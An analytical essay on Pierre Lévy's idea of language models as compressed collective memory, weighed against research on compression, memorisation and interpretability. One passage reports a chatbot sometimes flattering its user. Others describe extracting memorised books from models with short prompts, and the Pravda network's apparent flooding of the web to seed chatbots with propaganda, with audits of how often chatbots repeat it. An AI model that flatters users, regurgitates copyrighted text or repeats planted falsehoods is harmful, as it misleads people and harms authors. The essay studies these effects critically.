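# Pierre Lévy on ChatGPT and generative AI as compressed collective memory

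## Lévy's idea of collective intelligence and his writings on AI

Pierre Lévy (born in 1956) is a French philosopher of digital culture, best known for *L'intelligence collective* (1994), a book about what people could think and learn together once computer networks connected them. Since 2023 he has applied the book's ideas to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and to rival chatbots. These programs are language models, which developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text and then adjust to answer requests. In *Learning in collective intelligence with artificial intelligence* (2026), Lévy calls generative AI "a statistical compression of the immense digital memory" used to train it, and he rejects the usual picture of an autonomous mechanical intelligence. In his view, someone who asks ChatGPT a question is consulting what other people have recorded,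 through a new medium.

Lévy took a master's degree at the Sorbonne and a doctorate at the École des hautes études en sciences sociales in Paris, and later held the Canada Research Chair in Collective Intelligence at the University of Ottawa, according to Peters's *Interview with Pierre A. Lévy, French philosopher of collective intelligence*. According to the author's note under his *Reading the Present* (2026), Lévy is now an associate researcher at the University of Montreal, a fellow of the Royal Society of Canada and chief executive of INTLEKT Metadata Inc. Most of the texts on AI first appeared on his English blog, which is on the company's website.

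### Three kinds of collective intelligence

Lévy uses "collective intelligence" to mean the capacity of a human group, up to the whole species, to remember, learn and solve problems together through language, tools and institutions. In an interview with Farley and Lollini (2019), *Collective Intelligence, the Future of Internet and the IEML*, he credited the term to ethologists, who study animal behaviour. In his account, human groups differ from ant colonies mainly because they have culture. People store what they learn outside their bodies, in monuments, archives, libraries and databases, and each generation starts from what earlier ones left. He writes in *Intelligence collective, intelligence artificielle et partage du savoir* (2023), a post on his French blog, that nobody would be intelligent without this inheritance. He calls it collective memory, and most of it is now digital.

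In the same post, Lévy divides collective problem-solving into statistical, deliberative and stigmergic kinds. He illustrates the statistical kind with the English scientist Francis Galton's visit to an agricultural fair where 800 people, most of them stockbreeders, had tried to guess the weight of an ox. In Lévy's account, nobody guessed the exact weight, but Galton found that the average of the guesses was much closer to it than any single guess.

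Galton's figures, published in *Nature* in 1907, support the main point but not the details. He had 787 usable guesses of the ox's weight after slaughter and dressing, which was 1,198 pounds. His article gave the median guess, 1,207 pounds, which was 9 pounds, or 0.8 per cent, too high. The mean, 1,197 pounds, was only one pound too low, but it appeared only in a later letter to the journal. The crowd did extremely well, but Galton did not report that it beat every individual in it, and his numbers make that unlikely. Half of the guesses, nearly 400, fell between 1,162 and 1,236 pounds, and some of them almost certainly came within a pound of the correct weight.

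Lévy points out that the method works only if the participants do not confer, because their errors then fall in different directions and cancel out. This is one reason to keep partial election results secret until everyone has voted. Deliberative intelligence instead requires people to talk directly and exchange arguments. They either reach a consensus or divide over a few options they have weighed together. Lévy considers this close to ideal because the group knows what it is doing. But a large group can deliberate only through hierarchy and delegation, which make its reasoning harder for its members to see.

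Biologists use the word stigmergy, from the Greek for mark and work, for indirect coordination through traces in a shared environment. An ant carrying food home leaves a scent trail, which other ants follow to the food and strengthen on their way back. Lévy extends the idea to any writing that has no particular addressee, because it leaves a trace that strangers later find and act on. Online, the traces also include links, tags, purchases and "likes". Wikipedia combines this kind of coordination with two others, since its editors work through a common database, argue on discussion pages and sometimes vote.

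In the July 2023 post, Lévy argues that training a model on internet data combines stigmergic intelligence with statistical intelligence. In the first, people's traces accumulate in a common memory, which guides what they do next. In the second, the model extracts regularities from those traces. Deliberation is still missing, because nobody openly discusses how to organise the concepts in that memory.

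The statistical half of this is less rigorous than it sounds, because Galton's contestants filled in separate tickets, whereas people who write on the web read, quote and copy one another, so their errors need not cancel out. Lévy seems to accept this consequence, though not necessarily the point about Galton. On INTLEKT's blog in October 2023, he warned that neural models inevitably reflect common opinion and the biases in their data.

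### From expert systems to language models

Lévy saw AI as a medium long before ChatGPT. In the 1980s and 1990s the leading commercial form of AI was the expert system, a program that applied a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules (if the patient has these symptoms, consider that disease). Engineers wrote the rules after interviewing specialists. In the July 2023 post, Lévy recalls that he saw these programs as a way to pass know-how from the few people in an organisation who had it to the colleagues who needed it. He called them media for spreading practical knowledge, and thought it a mistake to treat them as autonomous intelligences. He held this view by 1991, when he published an article in *Intellectica*, cited in the post, whose title describes knowledge-based systems as media for transmitting expertise.

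He then extends the comparison to generative AI, where the crowds who produce the data replace the expert and the neural network replaces the engineer who codified the knowledge. Lévy (2025) repeated the argument almost word for word in an interview, *Are social networks and AI responsible for our misfortunes?* The comparison explains why he sees continuity where others saw a break in 2022, but it has a weakness, which he partly acknowledges. Experts knew they were being interviewed, and anyone could read the resulting rules, whereas a language model draws on web writers without their knowledge and extracts patterns that he says no human programmer could have worked out. The model is at least an unusual medium, because nobody can read it from the inside.

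To train a language model, developers cut text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers. The model then assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. An algorithm compares this prediction with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make that token more probable. After an enormous number of these corrections, the model can continue almost any text, but it does not yet answer questions dependably. Developers therefore train it further on sample conversations. In a step called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and more training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Developers of recent models also reward correct solutions to problems that a program can check, such as those in mathematics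 and coding.

### Signifier and signified

Lévy's account of what a model can get out of text relies on a distinction from the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure. The signifier is a sign's perceptible form, such as a sound or a string of letters, and the signified is its concept. Lévy (2022) had already described comprehension in these terms before ChatGPT, in *Semantics, artificial intelligence and collective intelligence*, where a listener turns a sequence of sounds into a network of concepts and a speaker does the reverse.

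Lévy gives the example of someone saying "I paint the small room blue" in *Human Intelligence, the Secret of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The listener matches each word to its concept and builds a syntactic tree with the verb at its root. To understand "blue", the listener must also know that it is a colour and that the speaker chose it over red or green. The listener then adds things that no dictionary contains, by assuming there is a person behind the sentence, connecting it to an actual room and perhaps having some feeling about the colour.

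Lévy argues that for a machine only the signifier exists, as sequences of 0s and 1s. In his account, a program that calculates the next word can still produce text that makes sense because the people who wrote the training texts meant something by them, and their meanings governed which words they put together. With enough text and computing power, a model can capture the correlations between word forms, which imply the corresponding meanings to a human reader.

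The answer is elegant, but the claim that nothing in the machine deserves to be called a concept is a philosophical thesis, and Lévy offers no test of it. He has also been inconsistent about it. In *The Digital Public Sphere* (2023) he wrote that models have abstracted structures and can therefore "conceptualize correctly" some forms they have never encountered, and he used nearly the same phrase in the June 2025 interview. Five months later, in the essay on human intelligence, he listed the ability to conceptualise among the things AI lacks. Perhaps he means two different things by the word, but he does not explain the difference, which matters a good deal here.

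### The texts, 2022 to 2026

Lévy's attitude to the phrase "artificial intelligence" has softened. VICE's *How the Internet's Collective Human Intelligence Could Outsmart AI* quoted him in 2015 calling collective intelligence "the opposite of artificial intelligence". He was probably objecting to the project of replacing human minds, because *Vers un changement de paradigme*, the French journal version of an essay on the limits of AI, says in a note that many pioneers of computing wanted to augment human thought rather than imitate it. It names Vannevar Bush, Douglas Engelbart and Tim Berners-Lee among them.

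The English version of that essay, *IEML: Towards a Paradigm Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, appeared online on 18 January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT. Lévy proposed combining neural AI, which learns patterns from data, with symbolic AI, which reasons over explicit concepts and rules. IEML (Information Economy MetaLanguage), an artificial language he invented, would link the two by letting programs compute the relations between meanings.

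Lévy built on his earlier ideas when he wrote about ChatGPT. *The Digital Public Sphere*, which he posted on 20 May 2023, already contains the compression idea, though not under its later name. It says that neural models "compress the actual data into patterns and patterns of patterns". It also describes human feedback as a way to correct the leanings of the data "by hand", or to accentuate them. His French post of 12 July added the three kinds of collective intelligence and the comparison with expert systems. In his post of 29 October 2023, Lévy put shared memory at the centre of a cycle of deliberation, decision, action and observation, and asked how to design that memory so that it serves the people who depend on it.

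In a journal essay of January 2025, Lévy examined the conditions that make computing possible, starting with the use of symbols, which he saw as what made our species human. Three posts followed in November. On the 4th, INTLEKT's blog published *Humanism and artificial intelligence*, a talk he had given to students in Porto Alegre, Brazil. In it he called AI the "probabilistic voice of collective memory" and observed that it represents tradition better on Homer or Plato, whom scholars have edited and annotated for centuries, than on current affairs, where it tends to repeat opinion. The essay on human intelligence came out on the 14th. On the 30th, in *AI is at the Heart of the New Communication Ecosystem* (2025), he described people, data and models as a closed circuit and shifted much of the ethical responsibility onto everyone who produces data.

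Lévy used the phrase "statistical compression" in his post of 30 January 2026 on teaching, where he argued that the more students already know, the more they can get out of a model and the more easily they can catch its errors. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Human Condition* (21 May 2026), the most speculative of these texts, he proposed the term "artificial person" for a model made individual by its user's documents, instructions and past conversations. *Reading the Present* (25 August) placed AI at the end of about 125 years in which electricity took over the recording and transmission of symbols, from early cinema and radio to the data centre.

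These writings are conceptual arguments. Lévy defines terms, draws historical parallels and gives examples from his classroom and the news, but he has not run experiments on models or measured what they retain. Some posts cite other people's reports, as the one of 30 November 2025 does on Russian propaganda sites. Others give figures without a source, such as the estimate in the essay on human intelligence that half of American workers use language models. Such texts can show that a way of describing AI is coherent and useful, but testing whether a model really keeps patterns and discards most of the record requires measurement.

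Lévy also has a stake in the case he makes for symbolic AI. In his posts of July and October 2023, he argues from the faults of neural models (errors of fact, no guarantee of truth, no way to justify an answer) to the need for explicit symbolic knowledge, and then to IEML, the language on which his company is built. His criticisms may still be right, and many researchers with no stake in IEML favour hybrid systems. But he had settled on this remedy before ChatGPT appeared, so his case for symbolic AI needs more outside support than his description of models as compressed memory, which he presented in January 2026 without mentioning IEML.

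## How a language model condenses the written record

In his 14 November 2025 essay on INTLEKT's blog, Lévy describes every text as belonging to two worlds. Its letters or sounds exist in space and time, while its concepts form a network that exists only for someone who understands it. Grammar, genre and social convention limit which words people put side by side, so the two worlds fit together in regular ways, and a model can capture these regularities from the letters alone.

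Lévy's example, "I paint the small room blue", illustrates how regular written language is. The sentence's syntactic tree and the choice of each word over its alternatives ("small" over "big" or "long", for instance) both produce patterns in written text. Anyone who collected thousands of sentences beginning "I paint the small room" would find that most continue with a colour. A language model's probabilities for the next token are much the same as Lévy's set of possible substitutes, with a number for each. His explanation accounts almost mechanically for these two layers of meaning, syntax and word choice.

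It works less well for what the listener adds: a person behind the sentence, an actual room and perhaps a feeling about the colour. The sentence might be an offer, a boast or a complaint that nobody is helping, depending on the history between the two people. People write about all these things, so text contains indirect evidence of them, and Lévy accepts that models capture some of it. But the room itself is not in the text, and in his account only a living mind can refer to it.

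English word order is a simple pattern. The patterns of patterns that Lévy has in mind are regularities in how such patterns combine, such as the difference between an estate agent's description of a small room and a novelist's. He argues that the model can produce new combinations of words because it has abstracted structures instead of recording everything. These combinations are only forms until a living reader turns them into concepts, stories and references to a world. In his January 2026 post, Lévy called AI "a digital interface between accumulated collective intelligence and living intelligence". He attributes even chatbots' apparent reasoning to training data rich in dialogues and demonstrations, but this explanation leaves out the training by reward that recent models also go through.

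Lévy names four pillars of contemporary AI: training data, computing power, statistical algorithms that roughly imitate networks of neurons, and "manual" work. The last covers specialised databases, knowledge graphs (maps of explicit relations between facts or concepts) and feedback from people who evaluate a model's answers. He concentrates on data and computing power because he thinks a program needs enormous quantities of both to recover so much from bare forms. The manual work deserves more attention than he gives it. People who rate answers and curate databases deliberately edit the condensed record that the other three pillars produce, and the finished chatbot reflects their edits.

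### Prediction as compression

Compression has an exact meaning in information theory, the branch of mathematics that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, and it depends on prediction. Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same language model, and the sender wants to transmit a text exactly, in as few bits as possible. The sender should give shorter codes to words that have a higher probability under the model. Under the best scheme, a word with probability p takes −log2(p) bits. Each halving of the probability therefore adds one bit. A word with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, one with a probability of a quarter takes 2, and one with a probability of a tenth takes about 3.3.

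The theoretical compressed length of a whole text is the sum of these numbers, with each word predicted from the ones before it. A technique called arithmetic coding comes very close to this length. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that the total corresponds to the model's cross-entropy on the text, which developers reduce when they train a model to predict. Training a model to predict text is therefore the same as training it to compress text.

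If all the words in a 50,000-word vocabulary were equally likely, encoding each one would take log2(50,000), or about 15.6 bits, and encoding the last four words of Lévy's sentence, "the small room blue", would take about 62. Given "I paint", a model might instead assign a probability of 0.5 to "the", then 0.1 to "small", 0.5 to "room" and 0.25 to "blue" (these probabilities are invented). The words would then take 1, 3.3, 1 and 2 bits, about 7.3 in all, and a receiver with the same model could recover them exactly.

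This works well even outside language. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang and colleagues (2023) used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to compress pieces of images to 43.4 per cent of their original size and speech recordings to 16.4 per cent. PNG, a format designed for images, reached 58.5 per cent, and FLAC, designed for sound, reached 30.3 per cent. These figures exclude the size of the model, which the receiver also needs and which is far larger than most files people compress.

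All of this is lossless compression, since the receiver gets the original back. Lévy, by contrast, is describing the model that remains after training, when most of the record has gone. To rebuild a text exactly, the receiver needs both the model, which holds what is regular in the language, and the coded message, which holds what is particular to that text. Developers keep the model but never store the coded messages for the trillions of words they trained it on, so nobody can decode the training text in full. This makes the model a lossy compression of the text, and Lévy's phrase is accurate.

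### What a model keeps

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) cite a Llama 3 model from Meta with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, or almost 1,900 tokens per parameter. To find out how much a parameter can hold, they trained much smaller models, of 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random sequences of 64 tokens. These contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them, and the number of bits it saves in encoding them measures how much it has memorised. As the researchers enlarged the dataset, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

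If that figure holds for a model hundreds of times larger, the 8-billion-parameter Llama can memorise about 29 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes), or roughly one bit for every 500 tokens of its training text. The number of bits per parameter depends on the task. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4, with the lower end from an experiment on synthetic facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 for models that had to memorise random labels. On any of these estimates, the model is too small to memorise the whole record.

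Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with real web text, after removing duplicates. The models memorised small datasets thoroughly, but once the text outgrew a model's capacity, it memorised less of each passage and predicted unseen text better. One theory is that a model without room for every passage has to share information between passages, and that this sharing is generalisation. With enough text, the models completed passages from their training data no more often than passages they had never encountered. Lévy writes that models can generalise because they have abstracted structures. The experiment suggests that they abstract because they lack the capacity to memorise every passage.

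Conklin, Hosking and colleagues argue in *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) that training is lossy compression. At successive stages of training, they estimated how much a model's internal activity reveals about the text it has just processed and about the text that comes next. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, whose developers publish its intermediate stages, information about the coming text rose first. Information about the input then fell as the model lost details that did not help it predict. The 1-billion-parameter version never reached this second phase. Later training on human preferences changed which information models carried but hardly changed how compressed it was, which fits the idea of an edited record. These measurements show how a model processes a given passage, not how much of the training text remains in its parameters.

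Language models have memorised nearly all of some texts. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1 per cent. This test is stricter than it sounds, because a model that gave every correct token a 90 per cent chance would reproduce all 50 only about once in 200 attempts. As a check, the researchers ran the test on books published after the models' training, and nothing passed except copyright notices and popular quotations.

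Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6 per cent of the passages sampled from Books3, a collection of pirated books in its training data. But memorised passages covered about 96 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, practically all of *1984* and 49 per cent of *The Alchemist*. The researchers got the model to generate almost the entire Harry Potter book from just "Mr. and Mrs. D". *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports the recovery of four whole books, nearly word for word, from a commercial chatbot, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

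About 43 per cent of the Harry Potter book lies in passages that Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce at least half the time when given the preceding 50 tokens. Each of these 50-token passages can be encoded in at most one bit, so there was almost no coded message to discard.

Lévy was right that models do not record everything, but they record some things very well, in the same parameters that hold the abstract patterns. The most likely reason is that their training text repeats those things. Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from their text, whereas the web is full of them. Cooper and colleagues found that models from several companies had memorised the same passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which contained famous quotations copied many times online. They caution that the causes of memorisation are not fully understood. Still, a model seems to keep word for word roughly what people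 have copied most, as societies have done with scripture and nursery rhymes. Lévy could easily fit this into his idea of collective memory, but he would have to drop the contrast between abstracting and recording.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang took a more critical view of this compression. In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (*The New Yorker*, February 2023), he compared the chatbot to an image file that saves space by discarding detail and fills the gaps with plausible guesses. On this view, its factual errors are compression artefacts, and its paraphrasing makes it look cleverer than a program that quoted its sources. Chiang asked what use a blurry copy was to people who still had the original. Lévy would presumably answer that the original is far too large for anyone to read, whereas anyone can question the model. The memorised books suggest that some texts lose much more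 detail than others.

### Signifiers and concepts

The weakest step in Lévy's argument is the claim that only signifiers exist for a machine. He has wavered over whether models can conceptualise, even between two versions of the same sentence. The French post of July 2023 has "conceptualiser", but the English post of October 2023 on INTLEKT's blog has "categorizing". In the English post, Lévy then associates conceptualisation with symbolic AI, the kind he designed IEML to improve.

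In his November 2025 essay, Lévy denies that AI has any ability to conceptualise, but he has no doubt that animals have concepts, because they sort what they meet into prey, predators and sexual partners and act accordingly. He does not apply this criterion to machines, but because it concerns what a mind does, researchers can try a similar test on a model.

Researchers look for features, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that tend to occur with one recognisable idea. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin", and the researchers found that features for Texas were active as it produced the answer, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When they suppressed these features and activated the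 ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", so the original answer evidently depended partly on the Texas features. The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes.

A concept should also stay the same across languages. Anthropic asked its model Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time, and the model put the result into the language of the question. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports shared representations even in models trained without English or any other dominant language, so the shared features are not simply English ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025)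 identifies 540 language-specific features among two million in a small Llama model, where the features common to nine or more languages lie mostly in the early and middle layers.

Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, came closest to testing Saussure's distinction directly. Serbian is written in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and the two scripts share no tokens in Google's Gemma models, so the same sentence has one meaning but two completely different forms. Karne took 30 sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, and measured how much the models' active features overlapped from one sentence to another, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.58 for the same sentence in the two scripts and 0.28 for unrelated sentences. The gap was wider in the largest model, where the averages were 0.65 and 0.21.

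A sentence in one script had an overlap of 0.47 with its paraphrase in the other, which is more than a model would show if it had only learned to transliterate, an operation on forms. The study was small, covered one family of models, and did not test whether the shared features affect what the models write.

If language models have concepts, they differ from human ones. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 models with classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories. The models' groupings agreed with the human categories far better than chance. The models did much worse at judging typicality, the sense in which a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is, and for most of them the correlation with people's ratings was below 0.2. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress more aggressively than people do, at the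 expense of nuance. They found no correlation between this kind of compression and performance on a standard knowledge test. Conklin and colleagues, who measured compression differently, found that better-compressed models tended to score higher on benchmarks (a correlation of 0.52 across 47 models). Given these mixed results, it is too early to say that better compression makes a better model.

These findings make it hard to maintain that a model contains only signifiers. Some of its internal states stay largely the same when the wording, script or language changes, and in a few cases researchers have shown that such states determine the answer. By the standard Lévy applies to animals, these states look like concepts of some kind. He can still insist that a real concept must be rooted in sensation and conscious experience, but that is a claim about consciousness that needs its own argument,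 and none of these experiments bears on it.

### What the reader adds

Lévy's last step, in which the reader supplies the meaning, works whether or not the machine understands anything. The sociologist Elena Esposito reaches a similar position from a theory of communication in *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*. She argues that programs like ChatGPT succeed because their designers gave up imitating human intelligence, just as machine translation improved once programmers stopped trying to teach it grammar. She takes from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann the idea that communication does not require shared thoughts. Readers cannot access the mind of an article's author, but the article succeeds if they can form their own thoughts from it. On this view, an algorithm that understands nothing can still take part in communication.

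Lévy describes users as consulting the people who wrote the training texts. Esposito instead describes them as communicating with the algorithm, because in many cases nobody had formulated the answer in that form before. Her description better suits a new answer to an unusual question, but his is plainly better for a chatbot reciting *1984*.

The vocabulary of Vasilaki's *In Dialogue with Intelligence* (2025) is closer to Lévy's. She is a computational neuroscience researcher and calls language models "Collective Knowledge" because they reflect what people have written, argued and imagined. But she maintains that this knowledge is evoked in dialogue, not stored, and compares prompting to playing an instrument. Her evidence is her own long exchanges with ChatGPT, which sometimes echoed or flattered her and sometimes added an idea. The memorised books show that "not stored" is too strong, since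 a six-token prompt could evoke a novel only because the novel was in the parameters. She is right, though, that the output depends heavily on the prompt. When Cooper and colleagues lengthened their prompts from 50 tokens to 800, the share of *Beloved* they could recover from Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5 per cent to nearly 80.

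## People, data and models: AI as a medium of collective intelligence

In the French version of his post of 30 November 2025, Lévy describes a cycle that links people, data and models. People write articles, post videos, tag photographs and click "like", and these traces accumulate in a shared digital memory. Developers train models on that memory, and the models help people create more, which is then added to it. Discussions of AI ethics usually concentrate on the models and the companies that build them.

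For Lévy, generative AI is a medium between accumulated and living intelligence. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot why a patient should not take two drugs together. The pharmacologists' texts that the answer draws on are accumulated intelligence, and the nurse is living intelligence. If she posts a clear summary for her colleagues, a later model may learn from it. Lévy's own example, in July 2023, was the image generator Midjourney. He noted that its users traded instructions on a chat server with more than a million members and kept getting better at using the generator.

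The American scholars Henry Farrell (political science), Alison Gopnik (psychology), Cosma Shalizi (statistics) and James Evans (sociology) made a similar case in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies*, published in *Science* in March 2025. They argue that a large model is less like an intelligent agent than like writing or print, because it lets people use what others have learned. They also compare it to markets and bureaucracies. A price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and an official category similarly summarizes a population. Both lose most of the detail but let strangers coordinate.

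The comparison with markets brings in power, which is missing from Lévy's circuit, as is the company that chooses the data and sells the answers. Prices and official categories favour some people over others, and societies have had to build institutions to limit the damage. Farrell and his colleagues expect the same of large models, and they ask how the gains will be divided between the people who produce the culture and the companies that own the systems.

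Lévy concludes that people are responsible for what they publish, because it may train a model and so help to answer other people's questions, write their texts and teach their children. He thinks this responsibility is heaviest for journalists, teachers, researchers and others in authority, because models give their words more weight. He cites no evidence for this weighting, although developers do filter their training data for quality. For most people the responsibility is very small, because a model keeps little of any single post and mostly learns what many people repeat.

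### Propaganda in the data

Lévy's main example of people abusing the circuit is the "Pravda" network, which worries him because of its repetition. He describes more than 150 websites that pose as ordinary news outlets and repeat the Kremlin's line in dozens of languages. They publish 20,273 articles every 48 hours, or about 3.6 million a year, mostly automatically. Few people read them. In his view, they exist to become training data and so manipulate chatbot users. The French post adds that the main chatbots repeat or confirm the network's claims in more than a third of cases, a figure missing from the English version.

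The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, extrapolated the article count from a sample. According to *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda* (Shumlianskyi, 2025), the sample left out some of the most active sites, so the true number is probably higher. One of the network's English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month, which fits the idea that its operators are not writing for human readers.

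Lévy's "more than a third" comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time. The testers used 15 claims, such as the story that President Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's Truth Social in Ukraine, where the app had never been available. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* describes three kinds of prompt: an innocent question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a request from someone who wants to spread it. Ten chatbots, 15 claims and three kinds of prompt make 450 answers. The detailed percentages correspond to 151 answers that repeated the claim, which is one more than a third, so Lévy's figure is correct. Another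 217 answers refuted the claim and 82 did neither.

However, that figure is a third of the answers to questions about known falsehoods, and two of the three kinds of prompt came from someone who already believed the falsehood or wanted to spread it. NewsGuard replies, correctly, that such people exist and use chatbots. But an ordinary user cannot learn from this result how often a chatbot will repeat Russian propaganda.

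*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, found much lower rates. In April 2025 the researchers put 13 prompts to each of four chatbots, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Five of the prompts came from NewsGuard, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported the false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on it. The citations appeared in answers to very specific questions on topics that reputable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers blamed these gaps, which they call data voids, and found little evidence that the models had been deliberately "groomed". They also criticised NewsGuard for withholding its full set of prompts and for counting some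 claims as repeated when the chatbot had flagged them as disinformation.

Some of the difference may be due to timing, since NewsGuard tests claims while they are spreading and corrections appear later. The two explanations are also less opposed than the study's title suggests, because someone who wanted a chatbot to repeat a story would have a better chance with an invented one that nobody else had covered. In October 2026, the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* reported on tests that deliberately used such topics. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 per cent of 128 answers. The British think tank Demos, whose study InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) summarises, examined 3,000 answers about claims from one sanctioned Russian organisation. About one in six supported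 the claims, and 52 per cent rejected them. Results range from 5 to 70 per cent, so the choice of questions evidently matters a great deal, and no single figure can describe how chatbots behave in general.

Lévy also treats all of this as a problem of training data, but it is mostly a problem of web search. A chatbot that links to a Pravda page has usually just found it that way. Seven of the ten chatbots in NewsGuard's audit cited Pravda articles, and Sadeghi, quoted by Mezha, later attributed a rise in errors during 2025 to live search. A company can block a website from its chatbot's searches in an afternoon, but it may have to retrain the model to remove what it learned in training.

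DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, looked for the network in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. Its report, *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), found 37 English-language Pravda pages there in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab could not test their effect because the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on data ending in December 2023, before the network had published most of its articles.

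The model did complete, almost word for word, an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. Yet the researchers recovered nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Lévy writes that if two words often appear together in the training data, they will appear together in the answers. In practice, developers filter web data before training a model on it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, describes a multilingual model whose developers screened Russian state propaganda out of its data.

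Much better evidence shows that ordinary state media shape models through training. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues matched 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in a public training collection to media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. That was 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. They then trained an open model, Llama 2 13B, on more of this material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80 per cent of the time. Lévy's argument needs this kind of experiment, because the researchers changed the data and observed the answers change. Their audits of commercial models fit the result but are only correlational. When Messing, one of the team, repeated the audits on current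 models, the main findings held.

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) complicate the question of responsibility in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. They searched the web collections that developers use for pages from state-owned, state-funded or state-influenced outlets, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. In English, the share of these pages from government-controlled outlets rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025 (or from 33 to 82 per cent under an older classification). The latest jump came mainly from independent publishers blocking web crawlers. All these outlets together supplied only 0.19 per cent of English pages in 2025, but 17.8 per cent of Uyghur pages.

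Lévy asks people to be careful about what they add to the common memory, but he does not consider what happens when careful publishers withdraw from it. They may have good reasons, such as not wanting to give their work away to AI companies, but their withdrawal leaves more of the common memory to governments that are happy to supply their own material for free.

### News answers and Wikipedia

Lévy then asks whether developers should rely on established sources instead, and gives two reasons for doubt. One begins with a study that the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, carried out with the BBC. In his English post, Lévy writes that the study found that AI "produces fake news in 45% of cases". The French version, which says AI misrepresents the news in 45 per cent of cases, is closer to what the study found.

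For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They checked accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact, and found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common. In 31 per cent of answers, the assistant gave no source, a misleading one or the wrong one. Major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20 per cent, but this is not a rate of fake news, which normally means deliberate fabrication. Gemini raised the total considerably. The EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers and in fewer than 25 per cent of each of the others'. ASIS reports that, on questions about BBC news, the share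 of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51 to 37 per cent since an earlier study.

The broadcasters have a stake in the subject because assistants compete with them for readers. Still, their findings count against how Lévy assigns responsibility. An assistant that attributes a false statement to the BBC has mishandled its source, and the BBC could not have prevented this by publishing better articles.

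Lévy answers by pointing to the BBC's own failings. He writes that its director-general and head of news had to resign "a few months later" over the fabrication of false news about Donald Trump. In fact, they resigned less than three weeks after the study appeared, following criticism of how a programme had edited a Trump speech. Despite these errors, he is right that a mistake by a trusted source can do more harm than one on an obscure website, because people and developers are more likely to rely on the trusted source.

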